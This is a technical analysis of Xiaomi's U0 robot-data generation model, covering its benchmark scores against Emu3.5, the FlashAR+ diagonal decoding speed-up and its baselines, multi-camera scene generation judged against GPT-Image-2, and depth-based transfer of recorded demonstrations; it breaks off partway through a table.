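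The editing scores also fell. U0 scores 4.08 on ImgEdit, 0.33 points below Emu3.5, the model it came from, and 0.19 below Qwen-Image-Edit. The Emu3.5 score of 4.41 is from BAAI's table, which lists the first version of Qwen-Image-Edit at 4.27. The Qwen scores in Xiaomi's comparison match those of this version, so Xiaomi probably took them from an earlier publication instead of running the model again.

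| Type of edit | Qwen-Image-Edit | Emu3.5 | U0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an object | 4.38 | 4.61 | 4.21 |
| Adjust an object | 4.16 | 4.32 | 4.15 |
| Extract an object | 3.43 | 3.96 | 3.28 |
| Replace an object | 4.66 | 4.84 | 4.35 |
| Change the style | 4.81 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Change an action | 4.69 | 4.57 | 4.53 |
| Combine several edits | 3.82 | 3.69 | 3.27 |
| Overall, with two further types | 4.27 | 4.41 | 4.08 |

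U0 changes the style of a picture or the action in it almost as well as Emu3.5, but it is clearly worse at adding, replacing and extracting objects. Li and colleagues say the losses are largely limited to complex requests, such as those with several constraints. That description fits the comparison with Qwen-Image better than the one with Emu3.5, where U0 is also worse at simple edits of a single object.

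These differences are only estimates, because different teams ran the tests and settings can change a score considerably. On DPG-Bench, another test of how well pictures follow a prompt, Emu3.5 scored 88.3 in BAAI's own test and 72.5 in one by Luo and colleagues, who also report 4.24 for Emu3.5 on ImgEdit, with a different AI judge and a different stated scale. Some of the gap between Emu3.5 and U0 may come from test conditions, but these less easily explain why the counting score stayed the same while the position score fell by a quarter of the scale.

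It is also unclear which version of Emu3.5 the model started from. BAAI's published scores come from a version with an extra round of reinforcement learning on image generation and editing, while Li and colleagues write only that they started from the open-source Emu3.5. If their copy lacked that round, its scores may have been lower than BAAI's from the beginning. If it had the round, any further training, even on ordinary pictures, could have undone part of the benefit.

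### Whether mixing the tasks helped

The comparison suggests that U0 lost some general ability despite the mixed training. Li and colleagues didn't train a model on robot data alone, so the drop from 0.82 to 0.74 doesn't show how much mixing helped. Mixing may have prevented a much larger drop or made hardly any difference.

Research on other models supports the concern about forgetting, but not the claim that it is inevitable. Luo and colleagues found that further training often improved one ability of a combined image-and-text model while weakening another. Bai and colleagues list several such cases for BAGEL, an open model that both interprets and generates images. RecA, which trains the model to reconstruct images, raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 78.8% to 83.1% but lowered its score on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, from 71.6% to 51.6%. UniGame, which trains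 the model against itself, raised GenEval to 86.2% without lowering any of the five scores for image understanding. Whether a model forgets thus depends on the method and the data, though none of these experiments used robot recordings.

Emu3.5 is a more encouraging example. Robot examples made up about 9% of its fine-tuning data (14.1 billion of about 150 billion tokens), and the finished model was still one of the best at drawing and editing, so general ability can evidently survive a modest share of robot data. The share in U0's training was almost certainly much larger, because the sequential set alone provides nearly half the tokens. BAAI also did not train a version without the mixture, so its result doesn't show how much the general examples helped.

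The two benchmarks also miss part of what Li and colleagues want to preserve, namely rich semantic knowledge. GenEval mainly checks whether simple objects appear in the right number, colour and place. WISE would be a closer test, because its prompts require knowledge of subjects such as culture, physics and biology. Emu3.5 scored 0.63 on WISE, while most of the 15 models in Luo and colleagues' comparison scored below 0.42, but no score has been published for U0. If U0 kept its knowledge and only got worse at placing objects, the mixed training would have worked better than GenEval suggests.

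Outside laboratories could now answer part of the question by testing both models on GenEval, ImgEdit and WISE under the same conditions, since the weights are public and Luo and colleagues' software already runs Emu3.5. Measuring the benefit of mixing would also require training Emu3.5 for the same number of tokens on robot data alone. Xiaomi is best placed to do this because it has the private MiBot recordings and the exact training mix.

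## Generating an image faster with FlashAR+

U0's standard method takes 450.77 seconds to generate one 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image on an H20, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. This is too slow for producing robot training data in bulk. Redrawing 40 hours of demonstrations from three cameras at this size, with only one picture per second from each camera, would require 432,000 images and take a single H20 about six years.

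FlashAR+ is a faster method that Xiaomi developed for U0. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, it cuts the time to 16.56 seconds per image, or to 5.44 seconds when the chip works on several images at once. At 5.44 seconds per image, the same job would take about 27 days.

### Why one token at a time is slow

A large image takes 4,096 runs, and each can start only after the previous one finishes. The runs average about 0.11 seconds each.

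Programs already avoid much repeated work by using a KV cache. In every layer, the transformer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, and uses them to find and read relevant information when it processes later tokens. The cache stores these vectors, so each run has to process only the newest token. But the chip still has to fetch all 68 gigabytes of weights from memory for every run. Memory speed is therefore the main limit, as Zhou and colleagues point out in their paper on the original FlashAR. If one run processed 30 tokens, the chip would still fetch the weights only once, so the run would take little longer than for one token.

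Classifier-free guidance, a common way to make a picture follow its description more closely, doubles the calculation. The model scores the possible next tokens once with the description and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$z = z_{\text{without}} + w\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}})$$

Each $z$ is a list of logits, the raw scores that a program converts into probabilities. The number $w$ sets the strength of the guidance, and Zhou and colleagues used $w = 5$ for Emu3.5. At that setting, if a red patch scores 2 with the description "a red cup" and 1.5 without it, its guided score is 1.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.

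The two calculations don't depend on each other, so a program can do both in one run. On an H20, this cut the time for an Emu3.5 image of 512 by 512 pixels from 189.36 to 103.57 seconds, or from 0.18 to 0.10 seconds per token. U0 takes 0.11 seconds per token on the same type of chip, which suggests that Xiaomi's standard method already does both calculations in one run.

### From rows to diagonals

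FlashAR generates an image along diagonals instead of row by row. With rows and columns numbered from zero, the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ belongs to step $r + c$. Step 0 contains only the top left patch, (0,0). Step 1 contains (0,1) and (1,0), and step 2 contains (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0). The neighbours above and to the left of a patch belong to the previous step, so the model has already generated them and can generate all the patches of a step in one run.

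A grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns has $H + W - 1$ diagonals. A large image of 64 by 64 patches therefore takes 64 + 64 − 1 = 127 steps instead of 4,096, or about 32 times fewer. The diagonals grow from one patch to 64 and then shrink back to one. Smaller images benefit less. An image of 512 by 512 pixels takes 63 steps instead of 1,024, or about 16 times fewer.

The diagonal order comes from an earlier method called NAR, which requires training a model from scratch. *FlashAR* adapts an existing model instead. For Emu3.5, Zhou and colleagues used about 80,000 images with descriptions and 80 million training tokens. That is less than 0.001% of the 13 trillion tokens in Emu3.5's main training. The paper gives the share as about 0.05% of pre-training, but this assumes a total of 150 billion tokens, which is the size of Emu3.5's later fine-tuning.

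The original method generates a single image from text, but many of U0's tasks also start from images, such as a depth map for each camera. FlashAR+ treats everything before the target image, including the text and all reference images, as an ordinary prefix. The model processes the prefix in the usual order, which is quick because the tokens already exist, and generates only the target image along diagonals. During training, the algorithm measures errors only on the target image, so the model doesn't learn to generate the reference images.

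Li and colleagues describe the procedure for one target image but don't explain how it handles several camera views. U0 may finish the head view, add it to the prefix and then start on a wrist view. In that case, three large views would take 381 steps instead of 12,288, and each new view could still use the finished ones.

### What each patch can see

An attention mask determines which tokens the model can use when it predicts another token. Every patch of the target image can use the whole prefix. Within the target, FlashAR+ applies this rule:

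$$M(q,k) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,r_k + c_k < r_q + c_q\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is the patch the model is working on and $k$ is another patch of the target. The value is 1 (visible) if $k$ belongs to an earlier step and 0 otherwise.

Diagonal order changes which patches the model can use to predict each new one. In row order, it can predict the patch at (10,20) of a large image from 660 others: the ten full rows above it and the 20 patches to its left. In diagonal order, it can use 465, including (20,5), which is below and to the left, but not (0,40) in the top row. Emu3.5 and U0 learned to predict patches in row order, so they need further training to use diagonal order well.

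The mask also hides patches in the same step from one another. During generation, none of them exists until the step is complete. If training revealed them, the model would come to rely on information that is missing when it generates a real picture. As a result, the model has to treat the patches of a step as independent:

$$P(\mathcal{D}_t \mid \mathcal{D}_{<t}, \mathcal{C}) \approx \prod_{(r,c)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_t} P(y_{r,c} \mid \mathcal{D}_{<t}, \mathcal{C})$$

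Here $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the set of patches in step $t$, $\mathcal{D}_{<t}$ is the set of patches in all earlier steps, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the prefix. Unlike the token-by-token formula, this one is exact only if the patches in a step are independent given the earlier ones.

Suppose a tablecloth could equally well be red or blue, and neither the description nor the earlier patches determine which. If the model chooses the colour of two patches on the same diagonal independently, they will clash half the time. With the standard method, the model could match the second patch to the first. Such open choices are probably rare for large surfaces, because the first few steps fix the colour. They may be more common where a small object, such as a thin cable, begins. Zhou and colleagues list this independence as a limitation and suggest that a later version could let the patches exchange information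 or refine them over several passes.

### Two predictions and a gate

With FlashAR's two heads, a horizontal one for the token to the right and a vertical one for the token below, most patches receive two predictions, one from the left neighbour and one from the neighbour above. A gate mixes them:

$$z_{\text{fuse}}(r,c) = g(r,c)\,z_h(r,c) + \big(1-g(r,c)\big)\,z_v(r,c)$$

The lists $z_h$ and $z_v$ contain the logits from the horizontal and vertical heads. The gate value $g$ lies between 0 and 1. In the original FlashAR, a small neural network calculates $g$ for each patch from the internal features of the two neighbours.

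For example, the horizontal head might give a piece of cup a score of 2 and a piece of table 0, while the vertical head gives them 0 and 1. With $g = 0.8$, the fused scores are 1.6 for the cup and 0.2 for the table, so the cup gets a probability of 80%. With $g = 0.2$, the scores are 0.4 and 0.8, and the cup's probability falls to 40%. Patches in the top row have no neighbour above, so they use only the horizontal prediction. Patches in the left column use only the vertical prediction, and the model predicts the top-left corner from the prefix.

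The patch above is a better guide in some parts of an image, and the patch to the left is better in others. A patch halfway down a table leg, for example, probably resembles the one above it more than the one to its left. Zhou and colleagues compared a learned gate with a simpler fixed average on LlamaGen, a family of smaller image generators. The gate improved FID, which compares generated images with real ones, from 4.36 to 4.12 (lower is better).

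The team also had to decide where to attach the vertical head. The last layer of a trained model specialises in predicting the token to the right, so its features are less useful for predicting the one below. To check this, they froze a model and trained a new vertical head that learned how much to use each layer's features. The head gave more weight to the layers just before the last than to the last itself. FlashAR therefore starts the vertical branch before the last layer and gives it a copy of the layers it bypasses. In a LlamaGen model with 24 layers, branching one layer early gave an FID of 3.16, compared with 3.29 for branching at the end and 3.20 for branching three layers early. The chip can run both branches at the same time, so the extra layer need not lengthen each step.

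### How the heads learn to work together

U0's training for FlashAR+ minimises a sum of four errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fuse}} + 0.05\,(\mathcal{L}_h + \mathcal{L}_v) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The main term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fuse}}$, is large when the fused prediction gives the correct token a low probability. The terms $\mathcal{L}_h$ and $\mathcal{L}_v$ measure the same thing for each head's own prediction. Li and colleagues call the last term autoregressive distillation but don't give its formula. Distillation generally trains one model to match the probabilities of another, and here the model being matched is presumably the standard U0.

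The small weight on $\mathcal{L}_h$ keeps the model from relying on a single, poorly trained head. The horizontal head was already trained to work in row order and has to adapt to the new mask. According to Li and colleagues, it may not adapt enough without its own error term, and late in training the gate can collapse towards it, meaning that $g$ approaches 1. Further training can then make the pictures worse.

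It may seem odd that a gate would come to favour the weaker head. The way training adjusts the heads offers a likely explanation. For one patch, the main term sends them these signals:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{fuse}}}{\partial z_h} = g\,(p-y), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{fuse}}}{\partial z_v} = (1-g)\,(p-y)$$

Here $p$ is the list of fused probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Both heads receive the same correction, scaled by their share of the mix. This term doesn't require the horizontal head to be right on its own, because the vertical head can compensate for its mistakes. Where $g$ is small, the horizontal head receives a weak signal. If $g$ then rises, the vertical head's share of the signal shrinks, so an imbalance can reinforce itself. FlashAR calculates $g$ with a sigmoid, which flattens out near 0 and 1, making it hard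 for the gate to recover from an extreme value.

The term $0.05\,\mathcal{L}_h$ corrects the horizontal head directly, whatever the value of $g$. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with and without it, so the size of its effect is unknown. The current version of *FlashAR* also gives both heads a weight of 0.05, although Li and colleagues present the equal weights as a change from FlashAR. Xiaomi may have worked from an earlier version. The current version has no equivalent of the distillation term.

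To further protect the existing model, Zhou and colleagues adjust only the vertical branch and the gate for the first 20% of training. They then train everything together, but change the original layers at a fifth of the speed. On LlamaGen, this schedule gave an FID of 3.16, compared with 3.27 for training everything from the start.

### What the 83-fold speed-up combines

*Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* reports three times for generating an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from text on one H20:

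| Method | Steps per image | Seconds per image | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4,096 | 450.77 | 1 |
| FlashAR+ | 127 | 16.56 | 27 |
| FlashAR+ with vLLM | 127 | 5.44 | 83 |

Generating the image diagonal by diagonal cuts the time a user waits for it by a factor of 27. The number of steps falls by a factor of 32, but each step takes about 0.13 seconds instead of 0.11 because the chip has more tokens to process.

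The remaining factor of three comes from vLLM, the engine that processes many requests in a batch. It stores the KV cache in small blocks called pages and allocates them as a sequence grows. Because it doesn't have to reserve memory for the longest possible sequence, it can fit more sequences at once. For U0, Xiaomi added a scheduler that releases the tokens of each diagonal together and keeps the two guidance calculations for each image synchronized.

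In the fastest test, vLLM could run up to 28 sequences together. The 5.44 seconds is therefore a measure of throughput, the total time divided by the number of images. Xiaomi's project page labels it "single-sample latency", which would mean the wait for one image. Guidance requires two sequences per image, so 28 sequences probably correspond to 14 images. If the batch was full throughout, each image took about 14 × 5.44 = 76 seconds from start to finish, over four times as long as with FlashAR+ alone. vLLM may also shorten the wait for a single image generated on its own, but Xiaomi hasn't published a time for that case. Throughput is the more useful figure for a team producing thousands of training images.

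A bigger problem is that only the new method uses batching in the comparison. Xiaomi's July model card, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, includes instructions for running the standard method with vLLM but measures the 83-fold gain against the slow standard backend. The standard method should benefit more from batching than FlashAR+ does, because handling one token per run leaves more of the chip idle.

BAAI's model page for Emu3.5, which has the same size and structure as U0, reports that vLLM makes the standard method four to five times faster. A similar gain would cut U0's standard time to between 90 and 113 seconds, so FlashAR+ with vLLM would be about 17 to 21 times faster instead of 83. This is a rough estimate, but other measurements are in the same range. The *Emu3.5* paper reports that better serving software alone reduced the time for a large image from 512 to 120 seconds. The documentation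 for Luo and colleagues' test software gives about 110 seconds for Emu3.5 with vLLM on two A100 chips.

The advantage of diagonals may shrink further in large batches. Diagonals and batches both use a chip's idle capacity, so a chip that is already processing many images gains less from diagonals. When Zhou and colleagues tested FlashAR on LlamaGen, it cut the number of steps about eightfold, from 256 to 31, but the number of images per second rose by a factor of only 3.8 to 4.8, depending on model size.

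The speed-up reported for FlashAR depends heavily on the baseline. The project page for *FlashAR* reports a 22.9-fold speed-up on Emu3.5, from 130.10 to 5.68 seconds. The current paper reports a 13-fold speed-up, from 103.57 to 7.95 seconds. Its figure is lower because it compares FlashAR with the fastest standard version tested and also gives a longer time for FlashAR itself. Compared with the version that runs the two guidance calculations separately, the same 7.95 seconds would be a 24-fold speed-up.

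BAAI had already developed a different parallel method, DiDA, for Emu3.5. It starts with noisy tokens for the whole image and corrects them together over several rounds. *Emu3.5* reports that DiDA generates a large image in 22 seconds, or 10 seconds with better serving software. BAAI's model page still lists the DiDA weights as forthcoming, so Xiaomi could not have downloaded them. Zhou and colleagues trained their own version of this approach with the same number of tokens as FlashAR. The two were about equally fast, but FlashAR scored 80.17 on GenEval, while their version scored 74.22.

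### Whether the faster images are as good

Li and colleagues write that FlashAR+ preserves "most generation quality", but they support this only with example images. The examples show the same robot scenes generated by the standard method, FlashAR+, and FlashAR+ with vLLM. They look similar, but a few selected images can't show how often an object changes shape or a wrist view doesn't match the head view. U0's GenEval and ImgEdit scores come from the standard model, so they don't measure the accelerated version's quality either.

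The original FlashAR has better evidence. On Emu3.5, Zhou and colleagues found almost no change in the overall GenEval score, which went from 80.48 to 80.17. The categories moved more:

| GenEval category | Emu3.5, standard | Emu3.5 with FlashAR |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 100.00 | 98.75 |
| Two objects | 94.95 | 91.92 |
| Counting | 53.75 | 53.75 |
| Colours | 90.96 | 92.55 |
| Position | 73.00 | 80.00 |
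| Attribute binding | 70.25 | 64.00 |

The score for attribute binding, already one of U0's weak points, fell by six points, while the score for position rose by seven. Some of this may be chance or an effect of the additional training images. On GLM-Image, another large image generator, the overall score fell from 70.34 to 68.97 with a 12-fold speed-up. These results make a large loss of quality in U0 unlikely. But they come from single pictures generated from text, at 512 by 512 pixels for Emu3.5. Robot data also requires several views that agree and objects that stay exactly where they were when the movement was recorded, and GenEval would not detect a cup that had shifted by a centimetre.

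Li and colleagues also don't report which version generated the extra 40 hours of recordings per task for the robot test. If FlashAR+ generated them, the robots' improvement would be good evidence that its images are accurate enough for training. A team that uses FlashAR+ can't assume the same benefit if the recordings came from the standard method.

### Why video is still slow

FlashAR+ doesn't yet help with video, because the September model card, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, lists no FlashAR variant of the Sequence versions. Xiaomi has not published how long a video clip takes to generate, but clips in the training data average about 19,000 tokens. At the image test's rate of 0.11 seconds per token, one H20 would take about 35 minutes to generate a clip of that length. The chip could produce around 41 clips a day, each about four seconds long at five frames per second and 512 by 512 pixels.

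The true time could be somewhat shorter, because the 19,000 tokens include the first frame and any pictures of the robot's planned positions, which the model receives as input. It could also be longer, because the model has to read a growing KV cache to generate each new token. The smaller U0-4B-Sequence should be faster.

Generating patches diagonal by diagonal could in principle speed up video too. If each frame took 63 steps at 0.13 seconds each, 18 frames would take about two and a half minutes. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend their method to video, where the model could also use the patch at the same position in the previous frame to predict each new one.

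## Generating a starting scene for several cameras

The user supplies a robot type and a description, and U0 draws what the robot's head and wrist cameras would see just before a task starts. Nobody has to build or record the scene first. Possible settings include tabletops, kitchens and warehouses.

The prompts in Li and colleagues' test name a type of robot arm and describe the workspace, the objects, the lighting and the background. A made-up prompt in this format might name a two-armed robot and ask for:

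- **workspace:** a wooden kitchen counter
- **objects:** a red cup on the left, a white plate in the middle and a sponge on the right
- **lighting:** evening sun from a window on the left
- **background:** a tiled wall with a shelf

The head view should show the whole counter, with both arms reaching into the picture and the three objects in the right order. The left wrist camera is much closer, so the cup might fill a third of its picture, with only the rim of the plate behind it. The right wrist camera might show the sponge and the far side of the plate but miss the cup. Sunlight has to come from the same window in all three pictures, with matching shadows.

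The prompt contains no joint angles or camera coordinates, so U0 has to infer from the robot's name what the arms look like, where the cameras sit and how wide an angle they cover. U0 also sets the starting posture of the arms, which determines what the wrist cameras can see. Its successor, U1, lets the user set the position of both arms and how far the grippers are open, according to *小米发布Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

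### What makes the views agree

Three views agree if one arrangement of objects and one arm posture could have produced all of them. The standard formula for a camera makes this exact. A point $X$ on an object appears in the picture from camera $i$ at the position

$$p_i = \operatorname{proj}\big(K_i\,(R_i(q)\,X + t_i(q))\big).$$

Here $q$ is the robot's joint state. $R_i$ and $t_i$ convert the point's position into the camera's coordinates, and $K_i$ describes the lens. The last step, proj, divides by the distance from the camera, which is why distant objects look small. The wrist cameras move with the arms, so their $R_i$ and $t_i$ change with $q$. The views agree if the same $q$ and the same points $X$ fit every picture, and if nearer objects hide whatever is behind them.

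The posture matters because the head view shows the arms. If the left gripper is above the cup in the head view, the left wrist view has to show the cup from above. A wrist view from the side would contradict the head view even if it showed the correct cup on the correct counter.

Small errors in the head view become large ones in a wrist view. Suppose both cameras have a focal length of 600 pixels, and the head camera is 80 centimetres from a cup while the wrist camera is 20 centimetres from it. Moving the cup by one centimetre shifts it by 7.5 pixels in the head view, less than half the width of one of U0's image patches, but by 30 pixels in the wrist view. U0 therefore has to detect differences within single patches of the head view to place the cup accurately in the wrist view.

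U0 learns from recorded observations instead of calculating this geometry explicitly. The views in those recordings always agree because the cameras filmed the same table at the same moment. U0 can learn, for example, that a cup to the left of the head view's centre usually appears at a certain place and size in the left wrist view of a particular robot. But nothing guarantees that the model will apply such a pattern correctly to an unfamiliar scene.

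Other systems build more of the consistency between camera views into their design. *Augmentron* (2026), a method for changing the surroundings in existing robot recordings, first generates a top-down image of the working area and six images of the room around it. A program then renders this scene from each camera's recorded position and pastes the original robot and task objects on top. The new background matches across cameras because every view is rendered from the same images. But the method needs a recording with known camera positions, whereas U0 can start from text alone.

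*ViewDreamer* (2026), a world model for robots with several cameras, is closer to U0. It runs a pretrained single-view generator for each camera, and the generators exchange information through a shared set of internal slots. Wrist views were still hard to keep consistent because the wrist cameras move quickly. A starting scene involves no motion, but U0 still has to get the close-up geometry right.

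### The comparison with GPT-Image-2

Li and colleagues tested scene generation on 400 prompts written by a language model. The 200 easy prompts described ordinary indoor scenes for robot work, while the 200 hard ones could describe any kind of place. For every prompt, U0 and GPT-Image-2 each generated images of the scene from several camera views.

GPT-Image-2 also received reference images of the robot from several cameras. Without them, the comparison would mostly have measured whether OpenAI's model had already learned what that robot and the view from its wrist camera look like. The references reduce GPT-Image-2's disadvantage but don't remove it, because U0 was trained on many recordings from robots of this kind. Li and colleagues don't say whether GPT-Image-2 generated the views together or in separate requests, which could greatly affect how well they match.

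People then compared the two results for each prompt side by side and chose the better one. The team shuffled which model appeared on the left, so that a habit of picking one side would not favour either. The annotators had two criteria:

- **View consistency:** whether objects kept the same position and size across the views and hid one another correctly
- **Instruction following:** whether the workspace, objects, lighting and background matched the prompt

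Xiaomi reports that U0 won 62.0% of the easy comparisons and 68.5% of the hard ones. With one verdict per prompt, that would be 124 and 137 wins out of 200. The margin of error would then be about seven percentage points on the easy set and six on the hard set, so U0's lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 6.5-point gap between the two sets could easily be chance, given their size. It is therefore only weak evidence against the expectation that GPT-Image-2 would do relatively better on open-ended scenes, where broad knowledge of the world helps most.

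Li and colleagues don't report how many people judged the pictures or how often they agreed. If several people judged each pair, their agreement would show whether the better one was usually obvious or mostly a matter of taste. If only one person did, the result could reflect that person's preferences.

It is also unclear how the team treated ties. If annotators could declare a tie and ties counted as comparisons that U0 did not win, 62.0% might mean 62 wins, 28 losses and 10 ties in every hundred. If the team dropped ties, the percentage would describe only the pairs with a clear winner. Both win rates correspond to whole numbers out of 200, and the win rates for transfer, 82.0% and 79.3%, correspond to 123 and 119 out of 150. This would be an unlikely coincidence if the team had dropped a varying number of ties, so each prompt probably produced one verdict, perhaps by majority vote.

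The lack of separate scores for the two criteria is a bigger gap. Li and colleagues write that U0 was clearly better at view consistency and only comparable at following instructions, but they publish a single win rate that combines both. An annotator comparing a consistent scene with a missing sponge to an inconsistent scene with every object had to decide which fault was worse. A robotics team might weigh these faults differently, because it can discard a scene that lacks a sponge or correct the description, but a cup in two places at once makes the scene unusable.

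Neither criterion explicitly covers the robot. A picture could have a forearm of the wrong length or a gripper with the wrong fingers and still win on the layout of the objects. A win also doesn't mean that the scene is good enough to use, because the annotators only chose the better of two results, and both could have serious errors. For training data, it would be more useful to know the share of U0's scenes without a serious error, which this kind of test can't measure.

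The result is also limited because Li and colleagues didn't compare U0 with Emu3.5 or with another generator built for several robot cameras. The test supports using U0 over a general model for this job, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from U0's design and how much from training on robot recordings. OpenAI has since released a newer image model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, which 凤凰网 lists among the models in Xiaomi's test of U1.

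### Why people judged the pictures

For transfer, the objects should stay where they were, so a program can compare U0's output with the original recording. An invented scene has no original to compare against, and many arrangements of the cup, plate and sponge would satisfy the same prompt. A program would instead have to check whether the generated views are consistent with one another. Li and colleagues used human judges because, in their view, no automatic measure does this reliably for a whole scene.

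That is somewhat too strong, since researchers had already published at least two measures that work without an original. *MEt3R* (2025) aligns two generated views in 3D and compares their features, which are numbers describing what a neural network detects in each part of a picture. It gives a gradual score and tolerates changes in lighting. It also doesn't require the cameras' positions, which would suit U0 because its prompts contain none. *MEt3R* also found that an older measure, TSED, could miss obvious inconsistencies in part of a picture while reacting to tiny geometric errors, so Li and colleagues had some reason for caution.

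*MVGBench* (2025) divides the generated views of an object into two groups, builds a separate 3D model from each group and measures how far the two models differ. If the views are consistent, the models should be nearly identical. The method works well with many views around one object, but a robot with three cameras would provide only one or two views for each model.

*MEt3R* would have been the more practical choice, although it compares two views at a time and robot cameras are a difficult case. A head view and a wrist view may share only a small part of the table, at very different sizes, and two wrist views may share nothing. A poor score could then mean either that the views contradict each other or that the measure failed to align them. Li and colleagues could have tested this by scoring real observations, which are consistent by definition, and then the same observations with one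 view replaced by a view from another scene. If the measure separated the two groups, it would have usefully supplemented the human judgments, and other laboratories could have repeated the test without hiring annotators.

### The AGIBOT G2

Li and colleagues show generated scenes for four types of robot. One of them, the AGIBOT G2, appeared in U0's training data only in simulation, yet the scenes generated for it look like photographs. The team takes this as a sign that U0 can combine what it learned about the robot from simulation with what it learned about how the real world looks.

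The simulated recordings may have come from *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), a simulation platform for humanoid robots that is one of U0's data sources, though Li and colleagues don't name the collection. The platform builds a scene from a written request and can then vary the lighting, layout, camera noise and shape of the robot within minutes. A model can learn from such recordings what the G2's arms look like and where its cameras sit. U0 could learn how real wood, metal and lamplight look from ordinary photographs and real recordings of other robots.

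Every training picture of the G2 looked simulated, so a model that copied its data would draw the robot in the clean, slightly artificial style of a simulator. The examples show that U0 can avoid this at least some of the time. This would help the maker of a new robot, who could simulate it and get realistic pictures before anyone had recorded a demonstration.

But the evidence consists of pictures that Xiaomi selected. Li and colleagues give no separate win rate for the G2, and they don't report how often its scenes looked simulated or had deformed arms. They also call the images aligned with the real world without comparing them with pictures from a real G2. An image can look realistic and still have the wrong geometry. If the simulator placed a wrist camera two centimetres too high, U0 would probably learn that position, and the realistic lighting would make the mistake harder to notice.

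A laboratory with a G2 could check this by photographing a few real tables through the robot's cameras and having U0 generate scenes from descriptions of them. The size of the arms, the position of the grippers and the width of the view should match the photographs, though the objects would not line up exactly. Training a policy on the generated pictures and running it on the robot would be a harder test. Xiaomi's own robot test used a two-armed robot made by ARX instead of a G2.

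### Why a scene is not yet training data

A generated scene has no recorded actions, so a policy can't learn from it by imitation. It also has no joint states, because U0 draws the arms without outputting their joint angles. Software would have to estimate the angles from the picture. Transfer avoids both problems by starting from a demonstration and keeping its joint states and actions.

Li and colleagues write that the scene generation pipeline produced the extra 40 hours of recordings per task for the robot test. But the same passage describes recordings with a new visual style and the original actions, which is transfer rather than scene generation. The gain on the real robot is therefore not evidence that training on scenes U0 generates from text helps.

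There are two obvious ways to add actions. A policy could propose a movement from the generated scene, but there is no real cup on which to test the grasp. Alternatively, U0's video model can continue the scene, and other software can then estimate the movements from the frames. Li and colleagues acknowledge that errors can build up over a long task with this second method, because U0 generates the scene and the video separately. For instance, if the head and wrist views show the cup inconsistently at the start, no later movement can be right in both.

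*IM-ENGINE* (2026) shows the work involved in turning edited images into robot movements. It starts in a simulator, which provides the shape and position of every object, the distance to each point and the camera's properties. An image model then edits an image of the scene to show the desired result, such as a mug hanging on a mug tree. Software recovers the mug's new position and orientation in 3D, a physics simulation checks and refines them, and a planner calculates a movement. U0's scenes come without shapes, distances or camera positions, so a similar system would first have to estimate them from three generated images. Any disagreement between the views would distort the estimates.

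## Changing the surroundings in recorded demonstrations

In transfer, U0 redraws the camera images of a recorded demonstration with new surroundings, such as a marble table and a dim orange lamp, but leaves the joint states and actions unchanged.

### From a recorded moment to a new training example

Turning one recorded moment, say from a towel-folding demonstration, into a new training example takes four steps:

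1. A depth estimator converts each of the three camera images into a depth map.
2. A person or a language model edits the description of the scene, for example replacing "blue cloth" with "cloth with a leaf pattern".
3. U0 receives the three depth maps and the edited description and generates three new colour images.
4. A program stores the new images with the old joint state, instruction and action.

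In the notation used earlier for a policy's training data, transfer makes this change:

$$(o_t,\, q_t,\, c,\, a_t) \;\longrightarrow\; \big(G(D(o_t),\, s'),\; q_t,\, c,\, a_t\big)$$

Here $D$ is the depth estimator, $s'$ is the edited description and $G$ is U0. Only the camera images $o_t$ change.

U0 receives a depth map of the scene but not the original colours. The map records the shapes of the table, the towel and the robot's arms, so whatever U0 draws has to fit those shapes. Printed patterns, shadows and paint barely appear in the map because they have little or no thickness, so U0 can replace them.

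The maps store inverse depth, so brightness is proportional to one divided by the distance in metres. Surfaces 70 and 80 centimetres from the camera differ by 0.18 on this scale, while walls at three and four metres differ by only 0.08. Most of the brightness range therefore covers the area where the robot works.

According to Xiaomi's July model card, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, the released code takes finished depth maps as input, and anyone starting from colour images has to install Depth Anything 3 separately. Training used a different estimator, Video Depth Anything. Images from wide-angle cameras also need their distortion corrected. The team did this for the box-packing robot's fisheye cameras before giving the images to either U0 or the policy.

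### Why the old labels still fit

When an operator steers a robot towards a towel, the right movement depends on where the towel is and how it lies, and hardly at all on the colour of the table. In simplified form:

$$o_t = R(g_t,\, q_t,\, s), \qquad a_t = E(g_t,\, q_t,\, c)$$

The camera images depend on the scene's geometry, the robot's joint state and the scene's appearance. The operator chooses a movement based on the geometry, the joint state and the instruction, but not the appearance, so the recorded action remains correct when U0 changes only the appearance. If U0 also changes the geometry, the correct action is the one the operator would choose for the new geometry, but the stored label is still the action chosen for the old one.

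Such an error does more harm if it is always in the same direction. Suppose U0 always draws an earbud five millimetres to the right of its true position. The recorded gripper then closes five millimetres to the left of the drawn earbud, and a policy trained on these pictures learns to miss by that distance. If the errors are equally likely in every direction, they largely cancel out for a policy that predicts the average movement, though it will need more examples to learn the same precision.

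The arms have to stay in place too, because the policy receives the joint state along with the pictures, and a forearm redrawn at a new angle would not match the recorded joint angles. Xiaomi writes on its project page that users can recombine parts of a scene "without affecting robot pose or manipulation state". In the IT168 article, 辛 writes more cautiously that U0 keeps the arm's pose unchanged as far as possible. The evidence supports 辛's wording better, since none of the published measures covers the arm separately.

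An object's appearance sometimes affects how the robot needs to move. A grip that held a dry plastic cup might not hold a wet glass of the same shape. Xiaomi's team avoided most of this problem by not changing the description of the objects the robot handles.

### Control over five parts of the scene

U0 accepts a description either as ordinary prose or in the five parts that Qwen3-VL used to label the training data. A made-up example shows what each part can change and what the depth map still determines:

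| Part | Recorded scene | New scene | Fixed by the depth map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | White table with a blue cloth | Dark marble table | Height and outline of the table |
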